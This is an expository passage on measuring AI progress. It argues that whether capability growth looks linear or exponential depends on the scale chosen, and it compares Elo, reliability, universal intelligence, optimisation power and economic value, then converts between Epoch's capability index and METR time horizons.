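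This reply works against the figure of 133 but not against the strength scale. The figure is one ratio divided by another, so it doesn't compare distances on either scale. If the random player has a strength of 1, the median player has about 316 and Carlsen about 13.3 million. The median player is then about 315 above the random player, and Carlsen is about 13.3 million above the median player. These distances add up to the full distance between the random player and Carlsen. Someone who believes in measuring gaps by strength should therefore say that Carlsen's lead over the median player is about 42,000 times the median player's lead over the random player.

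A better reason to prefer Elo here is that it gives equal distances to equal odds. On the strength scale, 10-to-1 odds are a gap of 9 if the weaker player has a strength of 1, and a gap of 9 million if that player has a strength of a million. On the Elo scale, the gap is 400 points in both cases. This makes Elo suitable for placing players along a line to show how one-sided their games would be, but it may not be the best measure for other purposes, such as tracking how much a program has improved.

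### What survives re-scaling

Some claims about progress hold on every measure that ranks systems in the same order:

- **The order of the systems.** If one program is more capable than another on one of these measures, it is more capable on all of them.
- **The dates at which progress passes fixed levels.** The chess program in the table draws level with its opponent in year 8, whichever column the reader uses. Waiting times between named levels and the delay between two developers survive for the same reason.
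- **Whether there is a finite-time singularity.** This survives only between measures that go to infinity together.

Suppose AI took 20 years to get from beginner to club player at some game, and 10 years to get from club player to champion. Those durations are the same on every measure of skill, but the size of each gain depends on the measure. Progress sped up only on measures where the second gain is more than half as large as the first.

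The point about singularities comes from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which calls two measures "similar" if whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. A measure A and its logarithm are similar. If A has a singularity at some date, it passes every finite level before then, including 10, 10^10 and 10^100, so its base-10 logarithm passes 1, 10, 100 and every other finite level before the same date. In general, if dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach a given level is the sum of dA/f(A) over the small steps up to it. Measuring A on a different scale relabels the levels without changing when A reaches them.

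For example, the hyperbola 1,100/(11 − t) starts at 100 and reaches infinity at t = 11. Its base-10 logarithm is 2 at the start, 3.04 at t = 10, 4.04 at t = 10.9, and 5.04 at t = 10.99. The logarithm reaches 10 only about three and a half seconds before the singularity, then passes every finite number in the time left.

A singularity therefore depends less on the choice of measure than exponential growth does, but this is of limited help with real data. After ten of the eleven years, the logarithm has risen by only about 1, and many ordinary curves would fit it about as well as one with a singularity. The Forethought paper warns that measurements over a finite range can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

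Measures of the same progress can grow differently. The paper's example is mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system works, on average, before it makes a mistake. This can rise to infinity while reliability, the percentage of tasks the system gets right, rises only to 100%. Suppose reliability starts at 90% and gains one percentage point a year.

| Year | Reliability | Average number of tasks per failure |
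|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The values in the reliability column rise linearly, while those in the last column follow the hyperbola 100/(10 − t), which has a singularity in year 10, where it becomes infinite. All that happens in that year is that the system stops making mistakes on these tasks. The paper calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from how something is measured rather than from the thing itself. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from his coordinates.

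Chess has the same pair of measures in another form. The odds of success are the average number of successes per failure, so a program with a perfect expected score against its opponent, which means no failures, would need infinite strength. Its Elo rating would also have to be infinite. Strength and Elo have no upper limit, whereas the expected score can't exceed 100%.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* draws a warning from this about the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI published by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper describes it as somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's tests perfectly, at any length, but it might still lack other abilities, such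 as creativity or learning from few examples.

### Does the choice of measure make the distinction empty?

The sceptical argument can't apply to every quantity. If it did, there would be no fact about whether savings grow exponentially under compound interest, since the logarithm of the balance grows linearly. People have good reasons to measure savings in pounds, because shops set prices in pounds and adding the balances of two accounts gives the total, while adding their logarithms does not. "The savings grow exponentially" is therefore a claim about the balance in pounds, and it is either true or false.

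A claim about the growth of capability can be tested once its author has a reason for choosing a particular measure. Someone might choose Elo because equal differences in rating correspond to equal odds of winning. Gains of 50, 80 and 130 points in three successive years would then refute the claim that chess programs gain 50 points a year. They would also refute the claim that strength, measured by the odds of winning, grows by a third every year, because a 50-point gain multiplies those odds by about four thirds. The claim that progress is linear in Elo and the claim that it is exponential in strength, at the matching rate, are therefore the same prediction.

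It matters that the author chooses the measure before seeing the results. The transformation φ in the proof above is defined from past scores, so it assigns numbers only to levels that systems have already reached. Someone who uses it to turn five years of scores into a straight line can't say what number a higher score next year will get. Once that score is known, they can choose whatever number keeps the line straight, so the line can't predict later scores. Elo's formula, by contrast, calculates a new program's rating from the results of its games, whether or not that rating continues the trend.

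The objection to Roth's post has more force against his unit of research than against his measure of intelligence. Roth assumes that an AI with twice the intelligence does research twice as fast. Exp I doesn't have this property, so it isn't an equally good measure for his purpose. But he gives no such definition for a unit of research. Another commenter pointed out that it is nearly as natural for each breakthrough to raise efficiency by a fixed percentage as to add a fixed amount, and Roth agreed that this made his exponential case more plausible.

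This objection is strongest against claims about intelligence in general. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes chess Elo as a narrow measure of cognitive performance and adds that nobody has a general measure that is meaningful across all possible minds. Without one, people may not even agree on which of two systems is more intelligent. If one is better at programming and the other at writing, their ranking depends on how much weight the measure gives each skill. Rescaling cannot turn one measure into another that ranks the systems differently, and the two measures may give different dates for when AI passed a particular human expert, as well as different shapes for the curve.

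## Which measure of intelligence should grow: the candidates and the case for each

Whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially depends partly on how it is measured. A measure can follow any curve if it has no maximum, but a score capped at 100 can't keep doubling, however quickly the systems improve. So it helps to know each candidate measure's zero, unit and upper bound before looking at data.

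### Benchmark percentages

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and an AI system's score is usually the percentage it gets right. This measure requires few assumptions, since anyone with the tasks and answers can check the count.

A percentage score can grow linearly or exponentially only for a while, because it can't exceed 100%. A system that starts at 20% and gains 10 percentage points a year reaches 100% after eight years. If it doubled its score every year instead, it would need to score 160% after three.

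A percentage score covers only the range of ability that its test measures. A system that scores 0% on research mathematics may write excellent English, and one that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25%. A system that scores 100% may be able to answer harder questions, but the test has none. Test makers then replace the test, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that human scores on the old one are then of little use.

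Equal gains in percentage points can also differ greatly in importance. For a system that reads X-rays without supervision, going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the mistakes. For one that searches for new antibiotics, going from a 0% to a 1% success rate may matter more than all later gains combined.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) contrasts such scores with capability in the psychologists' sense, an underlying property that predicts success on tasks of known difficulty. Item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model, estimates such a property. The estimate has no ceiling, but it lacks the true zero that those scores have, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it as an interval scale.

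### Prediction error

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its prediction error, or log loss, is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. This value is one bit when p is 1/2 and three bits when p is 1/8.

Better predictors can also compress text into fewer bits, so a researcher named Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with a compression test. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which describes the proposal, puts the best compressors of the time at about 1.5 bits per character of English.

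Prediction error has a unit and a zero, but no model can reach zero because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, can't be predicted from the words before it. The error therefore falls towards a floor that nobody knows exactly. Suppose the floor is 1 bit per character and a series of models scores 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and 1.0625. Progress appears to be stopping if we look at the raw scores, but the distance from the floor halves each time, so its reciprocal doubles, from 2 to 4, 8 and 16.

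If the true floor were 0.9, the distance to it would shrink by 42%, then 36%, then 28%, so the reciprocal of that distance would no longer grow exponentially. The improvements would still halve each time, wherever the floor was.

The larger problem is that saving a bit on one kind of text can take far more intelligence than saving a bit on another. Suppose a good model predicts a detective novel of 500,000 characters at 1 bit per character. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a model that works out who did it saves three bits when the detective names the murderer. That improves its average by 0.0006%, much less than it would gain by predicting the author's punctuation slightly better. Like reaction time in humans, prediction error is related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

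### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* sets out Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

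The measure favors breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to good results scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The preference for 10 does seem a weak reason for the weights, because it shows how to guess when the evidence doesn't settle the answer, not how much each environment should count.

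The weights also determine how growth appears in the score. No agent can score higher than AIXI, a theoretical agent that always makes the best possible choice. Suppose the simplest group of environments carries half the total weight, the next group a quarter, and so on. An agent that masters one more group every year scores 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, so steady progress through harder environments looks like a slowdown. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on the simpler ones almost completely determines the score.

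An agent that acts at random still collects some reward, so a score of zero does not mean an absence of intelligence either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a symmetrical choice of weights gives a random agent a score of 1/2. With those weights, an agent that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 improves by 17% measured from zero but doubles its lead over random behaviour.

Even the ranking of agents depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly this can go:

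1. Choose any behaviour that a computer can carry out, such as always pressing the same button.
2. Build a reference machine on which one environment has a very short program and therefore a dominant weight. This environment behaves normally while the agent keeps pressing the button, and pays nothing for ever after the first departure.
3. On that machine, even a perfect agent has to keep pressing the button, so an agent that can do nothing else scores close to the maximum.

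They also show that AIXI can score close to the minimum when someone else chooses the machine, and they call the measure "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference, at least for highly intelligent agents. The button-pressing machine is contrived, but ruling out contrived machines requires a definition of a natural one, and Leike and Hutter report that none is in sight. Nobody can calculate the exact score either, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness therefore set out to build a practical test that approximates it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

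### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed measuring an agent by how unlikely its results would be without it. The method in his *Measuring Optimization Power* needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, and a way of counting the possible outcomes. The formula is

optimisation power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

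Someone who looks at 1,024 flats and takes the best has made a choice that scores 10 bits, because only 1 in 1,024 of the flats is that good. Taking the best of 2,048 scores 11 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of options at least as good as the one chosen, so an agent that gains one bit a year improves linearly in bits and exponentially in selectivity, the reciprocal of that share.

Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because real results are so improbable that the raw numbers would be unwieldy. A better reason is that bits can be added, while selectivities have to be multiplied. Finding the best of 1,024 flats and, separately, the best of 1,024 jobs counts as 10 + 10 = 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raises the hope that optimisation might have a universal unit, as information does.

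The worst possible outcome scores zero. If the number of outcomes is finite, the best one scores the logarithm of that number, and this maximum can be very low. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. The AI can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then searches the universe to make sure.

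The score also depends on which outcomes count as possible. If the flat-hunter's list also contained 1,024 ruins, the same flat would score 11 bits. Bits measure rarity rather than difficulty. Another reader compares two tasks that each produce ten million binary digits. Making all the digits the same scores 9,999,999 bits because only two sequences qualify, although a few lines of code can do it. Making the digits form a pleasant song scores fewer bits because far more sequences qualify, although most people would find it much harder.

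Yudkowsky replied that the row of identical digits seems easy only because people see the pattern at once. For someone who could only try sequences at random, it would be the harder task. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of results, but it also implies that the same number of bits can take very different amounts of intelligence. A third reader gives the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

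Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning that an intelligent agent achieves improbable results in many areas without using much computation. He doesn't equate intelligence with bits. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he accepts that bits match few of the quantities in the historical record and suggests that people who study growth may do better with quantities they can observe.

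### Speed and copies

Thinking speed and the number of copies of a system each have a true zero and a fixed unit, and only physics and money limit them. They can therefore grow linearly, exponentially or faster for a long time, but it is hard to decide whether they belong in a measure of intelligence.

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence includes efficiency, but Legg and Hutter's does not. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. In their formula, the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits however long the agent takes, so doubling the agent's speed does not change its score.

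Speed matters because real-world conditions often change while an agent is thinking, but it helps with some problems more than others. If a biologist spends half of a two-year project thinking and half waiting for cells to grow, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster can finish in just over a year. An AI that thinks a million times faster would save only about nine more hours.

Copies are most useful when correct answers are easy to recognise. If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 copies and 99% with 500. Exponential growth in copies then produces an S-shaped curve in the percentage of such problems solved. The same growth can be linear when measured in bits. If each copy picks an outcome at random and the operator keeps the best, every doubling in the number of copies adds about one bit.

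Yudkowsky describes several possibilities, including one in which returns diminish this way and millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one would. Copies that divide up the work and build on each other's results could do much better than copies that guess separately.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor guide to intelligence because a developer can buy it. With enough training examples or built-in knowledge, a system can become excellent at a task without being able to learn the next one. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

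efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over a range of tasks. The difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already seen. Of two systems that reach the same skill at the same game, the more intelligent is the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice.

A system that learns nothing scores zero. The ratio has no obvious unit, and researchers can't say exactly how much a large model already knows. The ratio may also have an upper limit, since a learner can't get more out of an example than the example contains. If a system needs 1,000 examples to learn a task and that number halves every year, its efficiency on the task doubles every year. After ten years it needs only about one example, so the doubling has to stop.

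Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, gives systems a few examples of each puzzle and scores them by the percentage of puzzles they solve, so scores cannot exceed 100 percent.

### Economic value

Another way to measure an AI system is by the economic value of its work. Money has a true zero and, when adjusted for inflation, a fairly stable unit. The measure has no built-in upper limit, so it can show any shape of growth. It is also closer than a test score to what many people want to know when they ask how quickly AI is progressing.

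But the value of the work depends on more than the system that does it. Suppose a translation system earns $1 million a year, and then a competitor appears and prices fall by 90%. Even if the system improves enough to do twice the work, its revenue drops to $200,000. Conversely, a small lead in ability can be very valuable if it lets a firm patent an invention first. Revenue can also lag years behind ability, because firms take time to reorganise around a new tool.

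Economic value measures what a system achieves with the resources available to it, as the story of the bank password illustrates. What people achieve also depends on their resources. Human brains have not grown in the last 20,000 years, but humans have learned to build power stations and travel to the Moon. Human intelligence has changed little over that time if it means individual mental ability. Measured as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, it has grown enormously, mainly through tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge.

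The table brings the candidates together.

| Measure | What zero means | Unit | Upper bound | Growth it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark percentage | no task solved | percentage point | 100% | linear or exponential only for a time |
| Prediction error | perfect prediction | bit per character | none, but improvement stops at a floor | exponential approach to the floor, but no lasting linear fall |
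| Universal intelligence | no reward anywhere | weighted reward | AIXI's score | linear or exponential only for a time |
| Optimisation power | worst possible outcome | bit | logarithm of the number of outcomes | any shape below the bound |
| Speed | no thinking | steps per second | physical limits | any shape below the limits |
| Copies | no copies | one copy | available hardware | any shape below the limit, in whole steps |
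| Skill-acquisition efficiency | no learning | none agreed | probably what the examples contain | any shape below the bound |
| Economic value | no value | inflation-adjusted dollar | none in the definition | any shape |

### Choosing by purpose

On one view, the right measure depends on what it is for. A hospital buying a diagnostic system needs to know its error rate, while an investor needs to know its revenue. Two people using different measures could therefore plot a line and an exponential for the same systems without disagreeing. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) asks evaluators to state what a higher score should mean, and warns that different theories define capabilities that are not directly comparable.

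Yudkowsky adds that a definition can build a mistaken theory into a question. A scientist asking why fire is hot might have defined fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in, when it was safer to point at the flames. Yudkowsky would judge a definition of intelligence by how well it helps to predict what happens.

A critic can reply that knowing the purpose of a measure is seldom enough to settle which numbers to use. A hospital that wants reliability could count errors per thousand patients or patients per error, and as with mean time between failures, the two can follow different curves. The hospital can still choose between them if it knows how much harm an error does. If every error does about the same harm, total harm is proportional to the number of errors, so errors per thousand patients shows how much harm each improvement prevents.

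### The thermometer

Others hope to discover the right measure, as physicists did with temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* describes how instrument makers marked their thermometers at the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water, then divided the distance into equal degrees. Thermometers with different liquids agreed at the two marks but not in between. When the mercury thermometer read 25, 50 and 75, the alcohol one read about 22, 44 and 70, and the water one about 5, 26 and 57. A bath that warmed steadily by the mercury thermometer would have warmed faster and faster by the water thermometer. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, anyone would have needed a thermometer they already trusted.

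In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed even when he filled them to different densities. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by the work an ideal heat engine could do, without relying on any particular substance.

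If intelligence is like temperature, researchers will find its proper measure by improving their tests and theories together until the laws become simple. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) makes a check similar to Regnault's. It grades puzzles by the complexity of the description that a reference language model needs to continue a sequence. If this gives a ratio scale, changing the reference model should multiply every ability by the same factor, as changing from kelvins to degrees Rankine does for temperatures. The paper correlates the abilities of twelve models, as measured with three different reference models, and describes this as only an empirical check. A high correlation wouldn't by itself establish a ratio scale, because Celsius and Fahrenheit are perfectly correlated but have different zeros. Zero difficulty here means that the reference model can continue the sequence without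 a description, and a stronger reference model may be able to do this for more of the puzzles.

AI researchers, unlike people who test humans, can reset a system, run it thousands of times and remove parts of it to see what changes. But nobody has identified fixed levels of intelligence that every good test should reproduce, the way every good thermometer gives the same reading in melting ice. Researchers also keep writing new tests to suit the latest systems, which makes results from different years hard to compare.

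Even a successful theory of intelligence might not settle whether growth is linear or exponential. Thomson, for example, proposed two absolute scales of temperature. An ideal engine running between 400 and 200 kelvins turns half its heat into work, and so does one running between 200 and 100. On the scale he proposed in 1848, those two drops in temperature are therefore equal. On the later kelvin scale, the first is twice the second. The 1848 scale is a logarithm of the modern one, so a body that cools from 400 to 200 to 100 kelvins in equal intervals of time cools exponentially on the modern scale and linearly on the old one.

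Both temperature scales describe the same physics. The later one had the advantage of agreeing closely with air thermometers, and it makes the pressure of an ideal gas proportional to its temperature. A theory of intelligence could likewise leave researchers with a measure and its logarithm, and they might have to choose between them based on convenience.

### Is there anything to discover?

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell argues that physicists tested whether the attributes they measure are quantities, with amounts that can be added and compared, but mental testers never did this for ability. He considers whether ability is a quantity an empirical question, and says psychologists assumed the answer by choosing a statistical model, as IQ testers do when they fit scores to a bell curve.

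Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 how to look for such a quantity using only the order of results. Suppose Ben does exactly as well on a hard question as Ann does on an easy one, and Cath does as well on the hard question as Ben does on the easy one. The step in ability from Ann to Ben then equals the step from Ben to Cath, since each makes up for the same increase in difficulty. If steps that are equal on one pair of questions are unequal on another, the pupils' ability doesn't have the structure the test maker assumed.

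A test that passed would answer much of Michell's complaint. However, as in the Rasch model, the equal steps could be equal differences or equal ratios, so the choice between linear and exponential growth would remain open. The steps would also measure only success on these questions, which may not be proportional to general mathematical ability. A test maker can relax the assumptions to include a wider range of questions, but will then usually learn only how the pupils rank.

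Some people conclude that there is no fact about intelligence beyond separate measures such as benchmark scores, error rates and revenue, so there is nothing else to describe as linear or exponential. This explains why the dispute has been so hard to settle, but it can't mean that every measure is equally good. Someone who judged cooks by how many plates they filled per hour would be making a mistake, even if they insisted that was what they meant by a good cook. People can also compare some gaps in ability without a unit. For example, a beginner at the piano is further from a conservatory student than one concert soloist is from another.

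Intuitive judgements about progress can count against a measure, though not always decisively. If a new model scores twice as high as the last one on a ratio scale, its gain equals all the earlier progress from zero. Critics find this absurd when the new model is a minor update. Defenders can answer that every doubling in exponential growth has this property, and that intuition is a poor guide to such growth. Until a theory settles these disputes, the most workable approach is to choose a measure that suits the purpose, because this lets people test claims about growth now.

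### Is intelligence one quantity?

Any single curve for intelligence assumes that systems differ along one dimension. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about superintelligence, accepts that they don't, but argues that animal intelligence isn't one quantity either and humans still far surpass chimpanzees. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is therefore impossible, but it doesn't help determine the shape of the curve, because a large gap can develop through linear growth, exponential growth or several unrelated curves.

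The main evidence for a single quantity is that scores on different mental tests correlate positively. People with large vocabularies also tend to do well at puzzles and mental arithmetic. Psychologists call the factor common to such tests g. AI models show a similar pattern across benchmarks. One number can therefore summarise many results fairly well and help predict how a person or a model will do on a test they haven't taken.

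The correlations don't show that the number has a single cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many independent abilities can produce the same pattern. If there are 1,000 small abilities and each test uses a random half of them, any two tests share about 250, and their scores correlate at about 0.5 even though no general ability is involved.

Another reason scores correlate among AI models is that newer models usually have more computing power and training data than older ones, which improves most of their scores together. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate in the same way among children aged 5 to 15, because both increase with age.

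A pattern within one group may also fail to hold across groups. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any human but can't read a sentence. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* raises the possibility that difficulty differs so much between humans and AI that a common scale is "wishful thinking".

Strong correlations between abilities also do not imply that the abilities grow in the same way. Suppose a series of models scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 on one skill and 10, 20, 40 and 80 on another. The correlation between the two is 0.96 and the models rank identically on both, although the first skill grows linearly and the second exponentially. The average of the two scores is 10, 20, 35 and 60, which is neither linear nor exponential growth. The average gets closer to exponential growth as the second skill is given more weight.

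## Comparing two growth curves in different units: the Epoch index and the METR time horizon

Two well-known charts of AI progress seem to contradict each other. The best systems' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen in nearly a straight line since late 2024. Over the same period, their METR time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has doubled every few months. The index is in points and the horizon is in minutes, so we can't tell which shows faster progress by comparing the numbers directly. There are several indirect ways to compare them, most of which can be explained using a piano as an example.

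### Ways to compare curves in different units

A pianist plays every A on the keyboard from lowest to highest, one per second. Each A is 12 keys above the last and has twice its frequency.

| Second | Key number | Frequency (hertz) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 13 | 55 |
| 2 | 25 | 110 |
| 3 | 37 | 220 |
| 4 | 49 | 440 |

The key number grows linearly and the frequency grows exponentially. If we plot frequency against key number, time drops out, and what remains is the conversion function:

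frequency = 27.5 · 2^((key − 1)/12)

This holds whether the pianist plays quickly, slowly or erratically. In general, if one measure rises by b points a year and a second doubles with every d points the first gains, the second doubles every d/b years. Real data scatter around the conversion function, and less scatter means the two measures track each other more closely.

Comparing the dates at which two curves pass the same reference point doesn't require a conversion function, because any transformation that preserves the order of scores leaves those dates unchanged. Suppose a girl overtakes her older brother in vocabulary in March but in essay marks only in September. Her brother is the reference point on both measures, so the six-month gap is a real difference between the measures, whatever their units.

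Changes of slope can also be compared, because the ratio between two rates has no unit. If the pianist speeds up from one octave a second to two, the key number rises by 24 a second instead of 12, and the frequency doubles every half-second instead of every second, so both rates have doubled. For the exponential measure, the rate to compare is the relative growth rate, which is the slope of the logarithm, because the slope of the frequency itself doubles every second even when the pianist keeps a steady pace of one octave a second.

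The research project AI Impacts measures sudden advances in technology by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Suppose the pianist has gone from key 1 to key 13 in a second and then leaps straight to key 49. The leap covers 36 keys, or three seconds of progress. It raises the frequency from 55 to 440 hertz, which is three doublings and, at one doubling a second, also three seconds. But someone who thought the frequency was growing linearly, by 27.5 hertz a second, would count the same leap as 14 seconds. This method removes the units, but its result still depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend.

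Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. If the edge of a cube grows by 1%, its volume grows by about 3%, so the elasticity of volume with respect to edge length is 3. Each time the edge doubles, the volume doubles three times. Elasticity compares percentages, so it only makes sense when both quantities have a true zero.

### How the two measures work

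For the ECI, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This is the Rasch model in its logarithmic form with one addition, the slope, because some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. Epoch illustrates the difference with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

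| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch estimates C, D and α together, using software that searches for the values that best reproduce the models' scores. Models don't all have to be tested on every benchmark, because those tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. Epoch doesn't give the software release dates, so the nearly straight line over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

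The scores don't fully determine the numbering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, fits the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It notes that the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every C and D, or if you divide every C and D by some number and multiply every α by it. These are exactly the changes that an interval scale allows. In the paper's numbering, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a rise of 66%. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-4 at about 126 and makes the rise 19%. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both depend on an arbitrary choice of numbering.

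METR starts with people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each AI model on the tasks and fits the formula

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is a slope that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. With natural logarithms, the formula is equivalent to

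odds of success = (h/t)^β

A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 has 2 to 1 odds of success on a one-hour task, so it succeeds 67% of the time. It succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon uses the time a person takes on a task only as a measure of difficulty, and does not measure how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

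METR's formula has log h where Epoch's has C, and log t where Epoch's has D, so the ability that METR fits is the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch publishes its fitted ability directly, as the ECI, while METR publishes the exponential of its fitted ability, which is the horizon itself. In chess terms, the ECI is like an Elo rating, and the time horizon is like Bradley–Terry strength. If both organisations had found the same steady rise in ability, Epoch's graph would show a straight line and METR's would show an exponential curve. Epoch takes the logarithm of the horizon when it compares the two measures.

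The formulas match, but that doesn't guarantee that the results will. Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans. Models might have gained ECI points without managing longer tasks, so we need data to tell whether C and log h rise together.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend. This is partly right, because if a test's tasks take people 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, each additional task solved roughly doubles the horizon. On METR's tasks, a doubling corresponds to a rise of about six percentage points in the raw success rate. But the curve does not determine when a model will solve the next task. If developers needed four months for one task, eight for the next and sixteen for the one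 after that, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen and the exponential trend would end.

### How many points go with a doubling?

When Epoch AI launched the index, it reported that a gain of 5 points appeared to correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The best models were gaining about 15 points a year, so the horizon should have been doubling about every four months. Epoch's later estimate of 14 points a year gives a doubling every 4.3 months. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time directly at 131 days for models since 2023, which is also 4.3 months. The estimates cover somewhat different periods, so the match is partly luck.

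Ho and colleagues derived a conversion function from models that had both kinds of score. They fitted it to about 60% of these models, chosen at random, and used the rest to check it:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

Capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). The formula implies that the horizon doubles each time C rises by ln 2/3.69 = 0.188 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.188 units is about 4.5 ECI points. The paper estimates frontier progress at 0.55 units a year. The arithmetic in a footnote gives a doubling time of about four months at that rate, but the main text gives five.

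Individual models give a similar but less tidy picture.

| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 293 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 719 minutes |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the METR time horizon doubled 5.9 times and the Epoch index rose by 23.8 points, or about 4 points per doubling. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 1.75 times and the index rose by 5 points, or about 3 points per doubling.

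Part of the second figure comes from a mismatch in the data. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293. The table has corrected horizons for the two Opus models but uncorrected ones for the first three models. If GPT-5's horizon should also be 8% lower, the figure becomes 2.7 points per doubling.

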